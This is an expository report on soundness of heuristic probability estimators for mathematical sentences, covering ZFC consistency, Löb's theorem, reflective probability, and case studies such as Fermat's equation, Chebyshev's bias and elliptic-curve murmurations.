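V meets all of the axioms' infinitely many requirements if it satisfies a few conditions. It must contain the whole numbers and every member of its members. It must also be closed under four operations: collecting finitely many members into a set, taking unions, taking the set of all subsets of a member, and replacing each element of a member with some member of V.

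Set theorists build towards such a V in stages. They start with the empty set, and each new stage is the set of all subsets of the previous one. The first six stages have 0, 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members. After infinitely many stages, they take the union of all the stages so far and continue from there. The first such union satisfies every axiom except the one that requires an infinite set. The stages just after it contain infinite sets but fail other axioms.

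A stage satisfies all the axioms if its position in the sequence is an inaccessible cardinal, a size too large to reach from smaller sets by unions and sets of subsets. ZFC proves that the process can always continue. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because it would then prove its own consistency.

This argument replaces infinitely many apparent coincidences with the single question of whether the process goes on long enough. Christiano and colleagues say they have no idea whether an estimator would find an inaccessible cardinal plausible. They claim only that the construction gives a concrete reason to think ZFC might be consistent, whereas a typical list of axioms comes with no such reason. This weakens the default argument but doesn't show that the estimate would end up above 0.

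### Löb's theorem and self-trust

Christiano and colleagues also suggest a self-trusting estimator. If shown that an argument for X exists, it would treat this as evidence for X, even without being given the argument.

A proof system can't trust itself in this way unless it already knows the answer. Say that a system T trusts itself about φ if it proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that T then proves φ outright. The proof uses a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then φ":

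1. If T proves S, it can check the proof, so it also proves that it proves S. Together these give φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
2. Because T trusts itself about φ, it also proves "if T proves S, then φ". But this is S.
3. T has now proved S, so it also proves that it proves S, and therefore it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", a system that proves "if φ is provable in this system, then φ" proves its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

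Christiano and colleagues think this doesn't prevent an estimator from trusting itself. The estimator would treat the existence of an argument as a reason that other arguments can outweigh. It needn't give high probability to the conditional "if some argument makes the estimate for X high, then X is true", which is sometimes false. For example, the argument from independence brings the estimate for the false sentence "there are infinitely many x with x and x + 1 both prime" to 1. An argument that brought the estimate for M to 1 would prove M false.

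However, Löb's theorem causes a problem they don't mention for the simplest form of this rule. Let Q be the sentence "some argument brings the estimate for X to at least 0.9", and suppose the estimator returns at least 0.9 for X when it receives only a proof of Q in T. If T proves Q, that proof is itself an argument of the kind Q describes, so Q is true. T can prove this implication from the estimator's code. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves Q, and giving the estimator this proof brings its estimate for X to at least 0.9. This works for any X, so someone could use it to make "ZFC is inconsistent" look probable.

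A small discount prevents this. If a proof that some argument reaches 0.9 raises the estimate only to 0.89, the proof of Q is no longer an example of what Q describes, so the reasoning fails. Another solution is to count only arguments that don't use the rule, such as ordinary proofs, which are enough for the consistency argument below.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, find a related obstacle for formal systems that reason about their own probabilities. Their basic system obeys the usual probability laws for finitely many sentences and gives probability 1 to every sentence it proves. They show that no consistent extension of this system can prove the general statement that everything the extension proves has probability 1.

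Their proof uses a sentence C that means "the system proves C, but C does not have probability 1". The general statement implies that C is false, so the system proves "not C" and gives C probability 0. It can then prove that it doesn't prove C, since otherwise C would have probability 1. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent.

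They leave open whether a consistent system could prove a conditional version, that φ has probability 1 given that the system proves φ. It appears that it could not. Their basic system gives probability 1 to every true mathematical sentence that doesn't mention probability, and 0 to every false one. "The system proves φ" is such a sentence, so when it is true, it has probability 1. Conditioning on it then changes nothing, and φ itself must have probability 1. The conditional version therefore implies the statement they have already ruled out.

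Unlike these systems, heuristic estimators are uncertain about arithmetic, including which proofs exist. The result of Cieśliński and colleagues rules out a system proving that everything it proves can be trusted. It therefore leaves open whether an estimator can treat the existence of an argument as a reason to believe its conclusion.

### From each finite set of axioms to all of them

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a self-trusting estimator that accepts ZFC could infer its consistency in three steps:

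1. For any finite set of its own axioms, ZFC can prove that the set is consistent. It can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite set.
2. The estimator treats the existence of these proofs as a reason, and becomes almost certain of the consistency of each finite set.
3. The finite sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the estimator becomes almost certain that they are all consistent. Since any proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many axioms, ZFC is then consistent.

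Whether the third step works depends on what "almost certain" means. Let Cₙ be the claim that the first n axioms are consistent. If the estimator's only uncertainty is a 1% chance that ZFC's proofs are unreliable, that same 1% applies to every n, so the probability that every Cₙ holds can still be 99%. But if each additional axiom adds a new one-in-a-million chance of inconsistency, the probability that the first ten million axioms are consistent is only about 0.00005, and the probability for the whole list is 0.

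An estimator can be certain of every Cₙ without being certain of all of them together, unless it obeys something like Gaifman's condition. For example, if a logical inductor reasons from ZFC and ZFC is consistent, its probability for each Cₙ approaches 1, because ZFC proves each one, but its limiting probability for "ZFC is consistent" is below 1. Its confidence can still extend far beyond the proofs it has checked. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction approaches 1.

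Requiring a system to take the third step can also cause trouble. Cieśliński and colleagues consider a second system, with an axiom that extends the laws of probability to infinite lists of claims, much as Gaifman's condition does. The system is consistent but ω-inconsistent. For a certain property, it proves that some whole number has it, but also that 0 doesn't, 1 doesn't, and so on. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as inconsistency. The problem depends on self-referential probabilities, so it doesn't rule out using the third step for claims about finite sets of axioms alone.

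Logicians can also take the step by assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, they can strengthen arithmetic by adding a statement of its consistency, or stronger axioms that partly express its soundness. Christiano and colleagues want to reach the conclusion using only the axioms of ZFC.

An inconsistent theory would also pass the first step, because it proves everything, including the consistency of each finite set of its axioms. The argument therefore shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts ZFC. Christiano and colleagues assume that the estimator already accepts the axioms, and say that a proof of a contradiction would overturn its conclusion. They consider consistency statements the best candidates for truths that have no heuristic explanation, but think it is too early to decide whether they lack one.

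### A probability assignment that nearly describes itself

The 2013 paper by Christiano and others showed that some coherent assignment P gives probability 1 to every true sentence of the form a < P(φ) < b. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof. The proof matches each coherent assignment P′ with the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to all claims of this form that are true of P′. This set is never empty, and it contains every weighted average of its members. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some assignment belongs to its own set, which makes it the required P.

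P avoids paradox by leaving slight uncertainty about its own exact values. For the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes P as assigning a 30% chance that the statement's probability is slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. An excerpt from the paper published by MIRI argues that allowing intermediate probabilities loses very little, because most meaningful claims already need them.

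However, self-reference rules out soundness for a reasoner that gives each sentence a single probability and describes itself as accurately as P does. As an earlier section explained, P must give probability 1 to the false sentence "P gives this sentence a probability below 1", and so gives its true negation probability 0. The treatment of G that Christiano and colleagues expect avoids this problem by limiting the estimator's self-knowledge. G's upper limit is below 1, but the estimator never becomes irrevocably certain of this.

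P also can't be certain that it is coherent and always describes itself in this way. If it were certain, it could work out that it must give the sentence above probability 1, which would make the sentence false. P would then have to give the sentence both probability 1 and probability 0.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* strengthens this result. An assignment like P can be certain that it is coherent, but it can't give any positive probability to the claim that it is both coherent and satisfies the inner reflection principle. The work behind the essay had sought a P that could do this and then gain more self-knowledge by repeatedly conditioning on the claim. A weaker claim that allows for small errors might avoid the problem. In the comments, one reader recalled that Christiano had a proof against a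 version of this for sufficiently small errors, and another outlined an approach but asked someone to check it.

P avoids one consequence of Löb's theorem. It assigns probability 1 to the claim that it gives "0 = 1" a probability below 1/2, so it also assigns probability 1 to the conditional "if P gives '0 = 1' a probability of at least 1/2, then 0 = 1". A direct analogue of Löb's theorem would then require P to accept 0 = 1, but P gives that sentence probability 0. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* nevertheless describes the problem of self-trust as unsolved, partly because nobody knew how to compute P.

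Logical induction, which came later, is computable and meets a looser standard of accuracy about its own probabilities. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its current probabilities, and to rely more on its future probabilities than on its current ones. If each day brings a new sentence saying that its own probability that day is below 50%, the probabilities assigned to these sentences approach 50%.

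## What the record of mathematics says about unexplained truths

Nobody knows how to prove that a deductive estimator is sound, but experience can still provide evidence for or against the claim. Christiano and colleagues predict that, if the claim is true, mathematicians should eventually find a heuristic argument explaining each lasting regularity they notice in numerical data.

No test can run long enough to refute the claim that an explanation will eventually be found, and without a formal estimator nobody can say exactly what counts as an argument. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask how many regularities remain unexplained after serious effort, and how quickly mathematicians explain one once they study it thoroughly. They judge that mathematicians have adequately explained a significant majority of the well-studied regularities, and that thorough study of one would very likely produce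 an explanation within months or years, not decades. Proofs are much harder to find. Someone who experiments with numbers for an afternoon can often find a new conjecture that is probably true but that decades of work would be unlikely to settle.

Only some explained truths test soundness. If the default estimate for a true sentence is already high, as for Goldbach's conjecture, soundness holds for it even if nobody learns anything more. A true sentence whose default estimate is 0 could violate soundness, because soundness then requires some further argument to exist. Fermat's equation provides examples of both kinds of sentence.

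### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in the 1990s. Christiano and colleagues use a standard argument to work out what the presumption of independence would have predicted.

Fix a, and look for solutions with b no larger than a. The sum aⁿ + bⁿ then lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ. Of the aⁿ numbers in that range, a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a are nth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for this a is about

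(2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2).

For n = 3 this is 0.26/a, and the sum over all a is infinite, so the estimated probability of a solution is 1. For n = 4 it is 0.19/a², and the sum is small. Counting the nth powers exactly gives a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all larger exponents together.

The estimate for n = 4 changes as someone notices connections:

| What someone notices | Effect | Estimate |
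|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 | Subtract 0.5 points | 2.3% |
| A smallest solution has no common factor | Multiply by 0.61 | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number crowd towards the bottom of the range | Multiply by 1.18 | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only remainders 0 and 1 on division by 5 | Multiply by 4/3 | 2.2% |

The case a = 6 takes one calculation. The only fourth power between 1,296 and 2,592 is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105, which is not a fourth power because it lies between 5⁴ and 6⁴. Christiano and colleagues place it between 4⁴ and 5⁴, but this error doesn't affect the result. The next correction holds because dividing a solution by a common factor gives a smaller solution, and only about 61% of pairs have no common factor.

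The factor of 4/3 is the product of 1/3 and 4. When 5 does not divide both a and b, the sum a⁴ + b⁴ leaves remainder 2 on division by 5 in two thirds of cases, so it cannot be a fourth power. In the remaining third it leaves remainder 1, and fourth powers are four times as common among numbers with that remainder as among numbers in general.

The last figure in the table leaves out three corrections. The same calculation for division by 16 multiplies the estimate by 16/3, while those for 13 and 17 multiply it by 4/7 and 2/3. Together, they bring the estimate to about 4.5%. Checking more cases has a larger effect than any of these corrections, because searching a few thousand values of a lowers the chance of a solution to about 0.01%.

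For exponent 4, the true sentence "there are no solutions" therefore starts at 97%, and soundness is never at risk. For exponent 3, the same sentence starts at 0. The method gives an expected count of about one solution with *a* up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million, but there are none. If three are expected, the chance of finding none is about 5%. Leaving out multiples of smaller solutions raises this to about 15%, so finding none is hardly decisive.

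The estimate fails because solutions for different values of a are not independent. A formula turns any solution for exponent 3 into a much larger one that is not a multiple of it, so a single solution would generate an infinite family. Bringing the probability of a solution to 0 also requires a more careful analysis, which shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

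Christiano and colleagues point out that mathematicians noticed this centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem. For exponent 3, though, the analysis and a check of small cases amount to a proof. The example confirms that a truth with a default estimate of 0 had a reason, but it doesn't show a heuristic argument succeeding without a proof.

Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. A similar count predicts infinitely many, but very few of them, with roughly one for d below half a million. A sound estimator would therefore need either a counterexample or a reason why there was none. For 219 years nobody had either. In 1988 Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

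95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Before 1988, a list of unexplained regularities might have included Euler's conjecture. The conjecture was false, so there was nothing to explain, and current lists may also contain false entries.

### Chebyshev's bias

An odd prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4, and there is no obvious reason for one to be more common. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that 3 usually leads. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the primes below 100, of which 13 leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. Remainder 1 first takes the lead at the prime 26,861 and next at 616,841. It leads infinitely often, so "remainder 3 never falls behind" is another false regularity that survives a long search.

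According to Christiano and colleagues, the values of N for which most primes below N leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 have a logarithmic density above 99%, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. This measure weights each N by 1/N, so the numbers from 1,000 to 10,000 count as much as those from 10,000 to 100,000. If the remainders were fair coin flips, each remainder would lead for half of all N by this measure, with probability 1. The default estimate of the probability that 3 leads for over 99% of N is therefore 0, so soundness requires a reason why it does.

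The reason involves powers of primes. The heuristic argument gives an even split only if we count prime powers as well as primes, with a square counting as half a prime, a cube as a third, and so on. The square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1. Squares therefore fill part of that side's share, which leaves fewer primes there. Below 100, the squares 9, 25 and 49 and the fourth power 81 raise the total for remainder 1 from 11 to 12.75, while the cube 27 raises the total for remainder 3 from 13 to 13.33. The gap of two shrinks to about 0.6. At one million, the squares account for a lead of about 84 among 78,497 odd primes. (A footnote by Christiano and colleagues has the primes biased towards 1, which contradicts their main text.)

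They believe that nobody recognised this argument for many decades. It follows from a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis, which has heuristic support but no proof, and they cite a 1995 paper by Jerzy Kaczorowski for the derivation.

This history fits the prediction that a reason exists, but not the prediction that it would be found within months or years. Christiano and colleagues can reply that their estimate assumes a thorough investigation, and that few people may have tried. But the estimate is hard to refute if any delay can be attributed to lack of effort. A fair test would fix in advance how much work counts as thorough.

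### Murmurations of elliptic curves

A more recent regularity comes closer to such a test. A certain kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x, defines an elliptic curve. Fermat's equation with exponent 3 also defines one, which is why one solution can generate others. An elliptic curve has rank 0 if it has finitely many solutions in fractions, and a positive rank if it has infinitely many. The curve y² + y = x³ − x has rank 1.

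For a prime p, we can also count the pairs of remainders x and y for which the two sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. We expect about p such pairs, and aₚ is p minus the actual count. For p = 11, the example has 16 pairs, so a₁₁ = −5. Number theorists already knew that curves of higher rank tend to have more of these pairs, and so lower values of aₚ.

*Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used standard statistical programs to predict rank from the first thousand values of aₚ, and the programs were right more than 96% of the time. The weights that one method gave to the primes formed a smooth, decaying wave. The researchers then averaged aₚ over 4,328 curves of rank 0 and 5,194 curves of rank 1, all with conductors (whole numbers that measure a curve's complexity) between 7,500 and 10,000. As p increases, each average oscillates around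 zero in a regular wave, and the waves for the two ranks are nearly mirror images. The researchers called this "totally unexpected" and offered no explanation.

They published it in April 2022, seven months before Christiano and colleagues predicted that mathematicians would explain such discoveries within months or years. Explanations came in stages:

- In June 2023, Cowan (2023), in *Murmurations and explicit formulas*, gave a heuristic account that ignored what he called a "mysterious error term". He also found a family of related objects with no clear structure and no murmurations.
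- In October 2023, Zubrilina's *Murmurations* (2023) proved the effect for a class of modular forms, a larger family of objects to which elliptic curves correspond.
- *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) proved a version for elliptic curves, but only under several unproved conjectures, and still described the original observation as mysterious.
- In April 2025, Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, gave the first explicit formula for elliptic curves.

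The argument behind the formula shows where the wave comes from. Each curve has a root number, which is +1 for rank 0 and −1 for rank 1. The values aₚ also determine a number aₙ for every whole number n. Sawin and Sutherland multiply each aₙ by the root number and add up the results for n near the conductor N. The curve's L-function, which combines all the aₙ, has a symmetry that turns this sum into one without the root number. When they then average over many curves, the average of aₙ is zero unless n is a perfect square. Each remaining term contributes a wave that depends on the ratio n/N, so the pattern stretches in proportion to the conductor.

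The argument so far is a theorem about numbers n without small prime factors, but the original pattern concerns primes. Sawin and Sutherland extend it to primes by treating them as a random subset of those numbers, which is a form of the presumption of independence. They say a proof for primes alone seems very difficult. Their formula agrees well with data on a very large collection of curves.

The explanation therefore took about three years, as predicted, and came before a proof, but it covers a modified pattern. Sawin and Sutherland order curves by the size of their coefficients, not by conductor, and average over a range of primes for each curve. They also give a prediction for curves of prime conductor ordered by conductor, which is closer to the original pattern. *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) compares this prediction with data. In *Murmurations in Short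 Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height*, Kumar (2026) proves a related result for shorter ranges of n and notes that nobody has proved a full formula for elliptic curves. Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the meaning of the pattern was still under investigation.

The observed averages also lie slightly below the predicted ones, a smaller regularity that the formula does not account for. Sawin and Sutherland suggest that curves of rank 2 or more might be responsible, but the proportion of rank 2 curves rises over the range they tested while the discrepancy shrinks. They expect the discrepancy to vanish in the limit, but it remains an open case until someone explains it.

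### A survey of open problems

Christiano and colleagues also took a random sample from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category "Unsolved problems in number theory" and looked for heuristic arguments that convinced them. They estimate that they could find one for more than 75% of the conjectures. About 30% follow from treating the primes as a random set of the right density, and about 6% from a count like the one for Fermat's equation. Most of the exceptions involve advanced concepts or need expert judgement, and the researchers think a specialist could reach 90%.

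The judges were the people proposing the idea, and they caution against taking the figures too seriously. Without a formal standard for arguments, they could not limit their own bias or measure how often someone can construct an equally convincing argument for a false statement, such as the argument that a³ + b³ = c³ has solutions. They also don't give their sample size. If 16 of 20 conjectures passed, for example, the true share could easily be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

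A more basic limitation of the survey as evidence for soundness is that mathematicians often propose a conjecture because a heuristic argument supports it, and a conjecture with a high default estimate doesn't test soundness. A more informative survey would collect well-confirmed regularities that looked improbable at first, as Chebyshev's bias and murmurations did. Judges with no stake in the result would assess the proposed explanations without being told which regularities had already been disproved.

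Even then, the collection might not be representative, because people may remember the regularities they managed to explain and forget the others. Christiano and colleagues reply that a completely inexplicable regularity would fascinate many researchers, so they would be especially unlikely to forget it.

This is a good answer for regularities that have become famous, but it doesn't cover those that nobody looked for. Christiano and colleagues say mathematicians succeed in proving so much because they avoid areas without the kind of structure that makes proofs possible. The Collatz conjecture, about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n by 3n + 1, could have belonged to a rich field of similar problems, but no such field developed, partly because nobody made much progress. The same habit could make explanations look more common than they are, because few people would be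 studying the areas where unexplained regularities were most likely to occur.

### Truths without proofs

Several mathematicians think that many mathematical truths cannot be proved. Their view conflicts with soundness only if those truths are also implausible, but the examples they give are usually very plausible.

One example is the sentence from the start of the report: for every N above 100, more than 1% of a structureless function's first N outputs are 1. Suppose someone computes the first 1,000 outputs and finds 500 ones. The sentence then can't fail before N = 50,000, and it fails there only if the next 49,000 outputs are all 0, which has an estimated chance of 2^(−49,000). The sentence's estimated probability is therefore almost 1, even if nobody can prove the sentence.

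Christiano and colleagues expect many such functions to exist, but specific examples are hard to identify. Simple functions usually turn out to have structure. Cryptographers need functions without it, and they rarely succeed by just choosing something that looks random. Gödel's sentences are easier to identify, because a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one cannot prove them. This may be why they remain the standard examples even if they are not typical.

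Freeman Dyson gave a simpler example in a 2006 collection of essays. He believed that reversing the digits of a power of 2 never gives a power of 5, apart from the trivial case of 1. He also believed that nobody can prove this, because the digits of large powers of 2 seem to follow no pattern. On average, about 3.3 powers of 2 and 1.4 powers of 5 have a given number of digits. If the reversed digits are random, the expected number of matches among d-digit numbers is about 0.5/10^(d−1). There are no matches up to ten digits, and the expected number beyond that is less than one ten-billionth. Dyson's sentence is therefore almost certain, whether or not anyone can prove it.

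John Conway's 2013 article *On unsettleable arithmetical problems* has an example similar to the Collatz conjecture. The rule replaces an even number 2k by 3k, a number 4k + 1 by 3k + 1, and a number 4k − 1 by 3k − 1. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on, and the question is whether the sequence ever returns to 8. An even number grows by a factor of 3/2 and an odd one shrinks to about 3/4. If the two are equally common, two steps multiply the number by about 9/8 on average, so the sequence tends to grow. If the steps are also treated as independent, the chance of ever falling from a large number M back to 8 is at most about 8/M. "The sequence never returns to 8" is a universal sentence that may well be unprovable, but a deductive estimator could still give it a probability close to 1. Christiano and colleagues describe their view of unprovability as similar to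 Conway's.

In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen prove one version of the claim that unprovable truths are common. For suitable axioms, the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to 0 as n grows, although the probability that a sentence of length n is true stays above a positive constant.

Calude and Jürgensen's proof develops Gregory Chaitin's principle that the theorems of a theory can't be much more complex than the theory itself. Critics had objected that this fails if complexity means the length of the shortest program that prints a sentence. The sentences "n + 1 = 1 + n" are all provable, but the shortest programs that print them become arbitrarily long as n grows. Calude and Jürgensen avoid the objection by subtracting the length of the sentence from the length of the program. Their theorem shows that few long truths have proofs,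 but it places no limit on heuristic arguments.

### Truths without reasons

Chaitin has also argued that some mathematical facts are true for no reason. His main example, the digits of Ω (the halting probability from an earlier section), is still consistent with soundness. A sentence giving the first k digits may have no explanation simpler than the digits themselves, but soundness allows this because the sentence's default probability is about 2⁻ᵏ, which is above 0.

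A real conflict would need an infinite coincidence, and the digits of Ω cannot provide one of the obvious kind, even though individual digits may have no reason for their values. Suppose a mechanical test can be applied to the first k digits of a sequence, for every k, and endless coin flips would pass at every k with probability 0. A standard theorem about random sequences then implies that Ω fails the test at some k.

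Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons is close to what Christiano and colleagues predict, but someone must decide which coincidences are outrageous. For example, e^π − π is about 19.9991, which is suspiciously close to 20, and there is a partial explanation. An identity for certain infinite sums implies that e^π is close to 8π − 2, so e^π − π is close to 7π − 2. Since π is close to 22/7, that is about 20. Each approximation adds an error of a little under 0.01, but the two errors cancel to within 0.001. This cancellation, which brings the result about ten times closer to 20, may be pure luck, and some luck of this size is expected with so many short formulas to try.

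Philosophers use "coincidence" for something milder than what soundness forbids. In a 2010 article in the journal *Mind*, Marc Lange argues roughly that a mathematical fact is a coincidence if its parts have no common explanation. One of his examples uses the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321. Starting from either end gives 16 such numbers, all divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 would prove this but leave it mysterious, since the chance that 16 random numbers would all be divisible by 37 is about 1 in 10²⁵.

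The even spacing of the three digits explains every case. If the digits are b − d, b and b + d, writing them forward and then backward gives the number 111,111b − 98,901d, which is divisible by 37 because both 111,111 and 98,901 are. By contrast, the thirteenth digits of π and e are both 9, and apparently nothing connects them. This coincidence is compatible with soundness, because two random digits agree one time in ten.

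Even a universal truth could be a coincidence in Lange's sense without violating soundness. Goldbach's conjecture might hold for each even number separately, with no common explanation that amounts to a proof. The heuristic argument from an earlier section would still make the conjecture almost certain.

Soundness does conflict with the view that some universal sentence is true although its estimate is 0 and no argument can raise it. An example would be the structureless function from an earlier section that happens to output 1 for every number. None of the examples from Dyson, Conway or Chaitin is of this kind. The best candidate that Christiano and colleagues know of is still the consistency of strong axioms, discussed in the previous section.

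If such a function exists, we could not identify it from experience. After computing a trillion outputs, all equal to 1, we could not tell whether the pattern was a coincidence, had a reason that nobody had found, or would fail later, as Euler's conjecture did. A long list of regularities that remained unexplained after determined study would weaken the case for soundness, but no single example could refute it.

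## What may be concluded from a soundness guarantee

If a designer guarantees that a reasoner is sound, the only inference this permits is that a sentence is false if the upper limit of its probability is 0. Inferring that a sentence is true because the lower limit of its probability is 1 is the same inference applied to the sentence's negation.

A current estimate of 0 is not enough, because a further argument might still raise it.

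### What does not follow

Each reasoner below is sound, provided that the axioms it uses are true, and each has a serious defect.

A high estimate doesn't show that a sentence is true. For example, a reasoner could return 0.01 for sentences it has proved, 0.99 for sentences it has refuted, and 1/2 for all others. This reasoner is sound, and even strongly sound, because its estimates are never below 0.01, but every sentence it gives 0.99 is false.

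Requiring a reasoner to respect proofs excludes this one but not a milder version. The milder version returns 1 for proved sentences, 0 for refuted ones, 0.01 for every unsettled universal sentence, 0.99 for the negation of each of these, and 1/2 for the rest. The universal sentence "the axioms are consistent" is true but unprovable, so it stays at 0.01 forever, and its false negation, "the axioms are inconsistent", stays at 0.99.

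Soundness doesn't imply calibration or coherence. A reasoner that returns 1/2 for every sentence, regardless of its input, is sound. It gives 1/2 to "the nth decimal digit of π is 7" for every n, but only 99,800 of the first million decimal digits are 7s. It also gives 1/2 to each of the ten possible values of a digit, so its probabilities for one digit sum to 5 rather than 1.

A sound reasoner's estimates also don't have to converge. Suppose a reasoner returns 1/3 for a sentence after an odd number of arguments and 2/3 after an even number, and the reverse for its negation. Its estimates never fall below 1/3, but they alternate forever between 1/3 and 2/3.

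Soundness doesn't guarantee good estimates by any particular date. If we change an excellent sound estimator so that it gives arbitrary answers whenever it has received fewer than a trillion arguments, the upper and lower limits stay the same, because either player in the contest can always supply a trillion arguments. The altered estimator is therefore still sound, but it may not give good answers within a human lifetime.

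### Why testing cannot confirm the premise

To use the valid inference, someone must first establish that the upper limit of φ is 0. Written out in full, the condition is:

for every whole number k above 0, there is a finite set A such that, for every finite set B containing A, Ẽ(φ, B) < 1/k.

The condition has three quantifiers, "for every k", "there is an A" and "for every B", and each makes it harder to check. For k = 100 and a particular A, the claim is that no B containing A brings the estimate up to 0.01. One such B would refute this claim, but no finite number of failed attempts to find one can confirm it. Finding such a B also would not show that every A fails, because a larger A might still keep the estimate below 0.01. Even if some A worked for 0.01, the same question would remain for 0.001.

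Suppose a tester has tried a billion sets of arguments and received an estimate of 0 for φ each time. One possible estimator returns 0 on every set. Another returns 0 on the tested sets and 1/2 on every larger set. Both fit the tester's results, but the upper limit of φ is 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

A proof about an estimator's code can establish facts about its estimates that testing cannot. For example, the code of a proof checker ensures that its estimate for φ stays at 0 once it has received a refutation of φ. But the refutation already shows that φ is false, so the soundness guarantee adds nothing. It also adds nothing whenever the axioms prove both that the upper limit of the estimates for φ is 0 and that the estimator is sound for φ, because the axioms then prove "not φ".

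A user therefore learns something new from the guarantee only if it rests on more than those axioms. Christiano and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove an interesting estimator sound, so the guarantee would probably be a conjecture, as would any conclusion drawn from it.

The length-based minimum, ε × 2^(−|φ|), removes one of the three quantifiers. If the guarantee specifies ε, the user no longer has to consider every k. The premise holds if some set of arguments permanently keeps the estimate at or below the minimum. For a 20-bit sentence and ε = 1/100, that minimum is about one in 105 million. The other two quantifiers remain, so testing still cannot confirm the premise. If the guarantee is only that some positive ε exists, the user cannot calculate the minimum for any particular sentence.

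### A sound reasoner that loses money

Suppose a reasoner trades at its own probabilities. If it gives a sentence probability 0.3, it will pay or accept 30 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if the sentence is true.

Until someone shows it a calculation of a given digit of π, this reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to the value 7 and 1/18 to each of the other nine values, for a total of 1. Once it has the calculation, it assigns probability 1 to the correct value and 0 to the others. It treats all other sentences as the proof checker does, so it is sound if its axioms are true.

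An opponent now sells the reasoner one ticket on each digit in turn, always before showing it the calculation. Each ticket costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The first 1,000 decimal digits contain 95 sevens, so the reasoner pays $500, collects $95 and loses $405. After a million digits it has lost $400,200.

The opponent doesn't need to predict any digit. The reasoner will keep losing about 40 cents a ticket as long as about a tenth of the digits are 7s. Nobody has proved that they are, but it fits all the digits computed so far. The reasoner's estimate for each digit is eventually right, which is all soundness requires. But it never changes how it estimates the next digit, and there is always another one. Logical induction avoids this loss in the long run, because its prices for distant digits approach 10 cents.

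The length-based minimum would not rule out the losing reasoner. Every true sentence about a digit ends at probability 1, far above its minimum, so the reasoner satisfies ε-soundness on these bets.

The minimum does limit a different kind of loss, the loss from selling tickets on true sentences too cheaply. Under plain soundness, the price of a true 20-bit sentence could settle at any positive level, so there is no limit to what the reasoner could owe for each dollar it collects. With the minimum and ε = 1/100, the settled price must be above one in 105 million, so the reasoner owes less than $105 million per dollar. That limit doubles with every additional bit. It applies only to settled prices and doesn't limit how many bad bets the reasoner makes.

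### Calibration, timeliness and selected arguments

A reasoner is calibrated on a collection of sentences if, for each probability p that it assigns, a fraction p of the sentences given that probability are true. Checking calibration would expose the losing reasoner, since only a tenth of the sentences about sevens to which it assigns 50% are true.

A claim that a reasoner is calibrated must specify the collection of sentences it covers. A reasoner that assigns 1/2 to everything is calibrated on any collection that contains the negation of each of its sentences, because exactly half of such a collection is true. Calibration also doesn't show that a reasoner knows much. A reasoner that gives every uncomputed digit a 10% chance of being a 7 is roughly calibrated, but it hasn't identified which digits are 7s.

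Calibration can be tested in practice for moderate probabilities. If a calibrated reasoner assigns 10% to each of 1,000 unrelated sentences, usually between 81 and 119 of them should be true. No such test is possible for the tiny probabilities in the length-based minimum, as an earlier section explained.

Timeliness requires estimates to be good within a stated amount of time, computation or argument. A specification can set a maximum error or require the reasoner to match another method that uses the same resources. The comparison is easier to test when nobody knows how accurate an estimate could be. For averages, such as how often a circuit outputs 1, random sampling is a natural method to compare against because its accuracy is easy to calculate.

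Soundness guarantees only that, after an opponent has argued against a true sentence, some reply could bring the reasoner's estimate back above zero. A user who has received the opponent's arguments but not the reply can still be badly misled. Resistance to selected arguments is a different property, which limits how far an opponent can move an estimate by choosing which arguments the reasoner receives.

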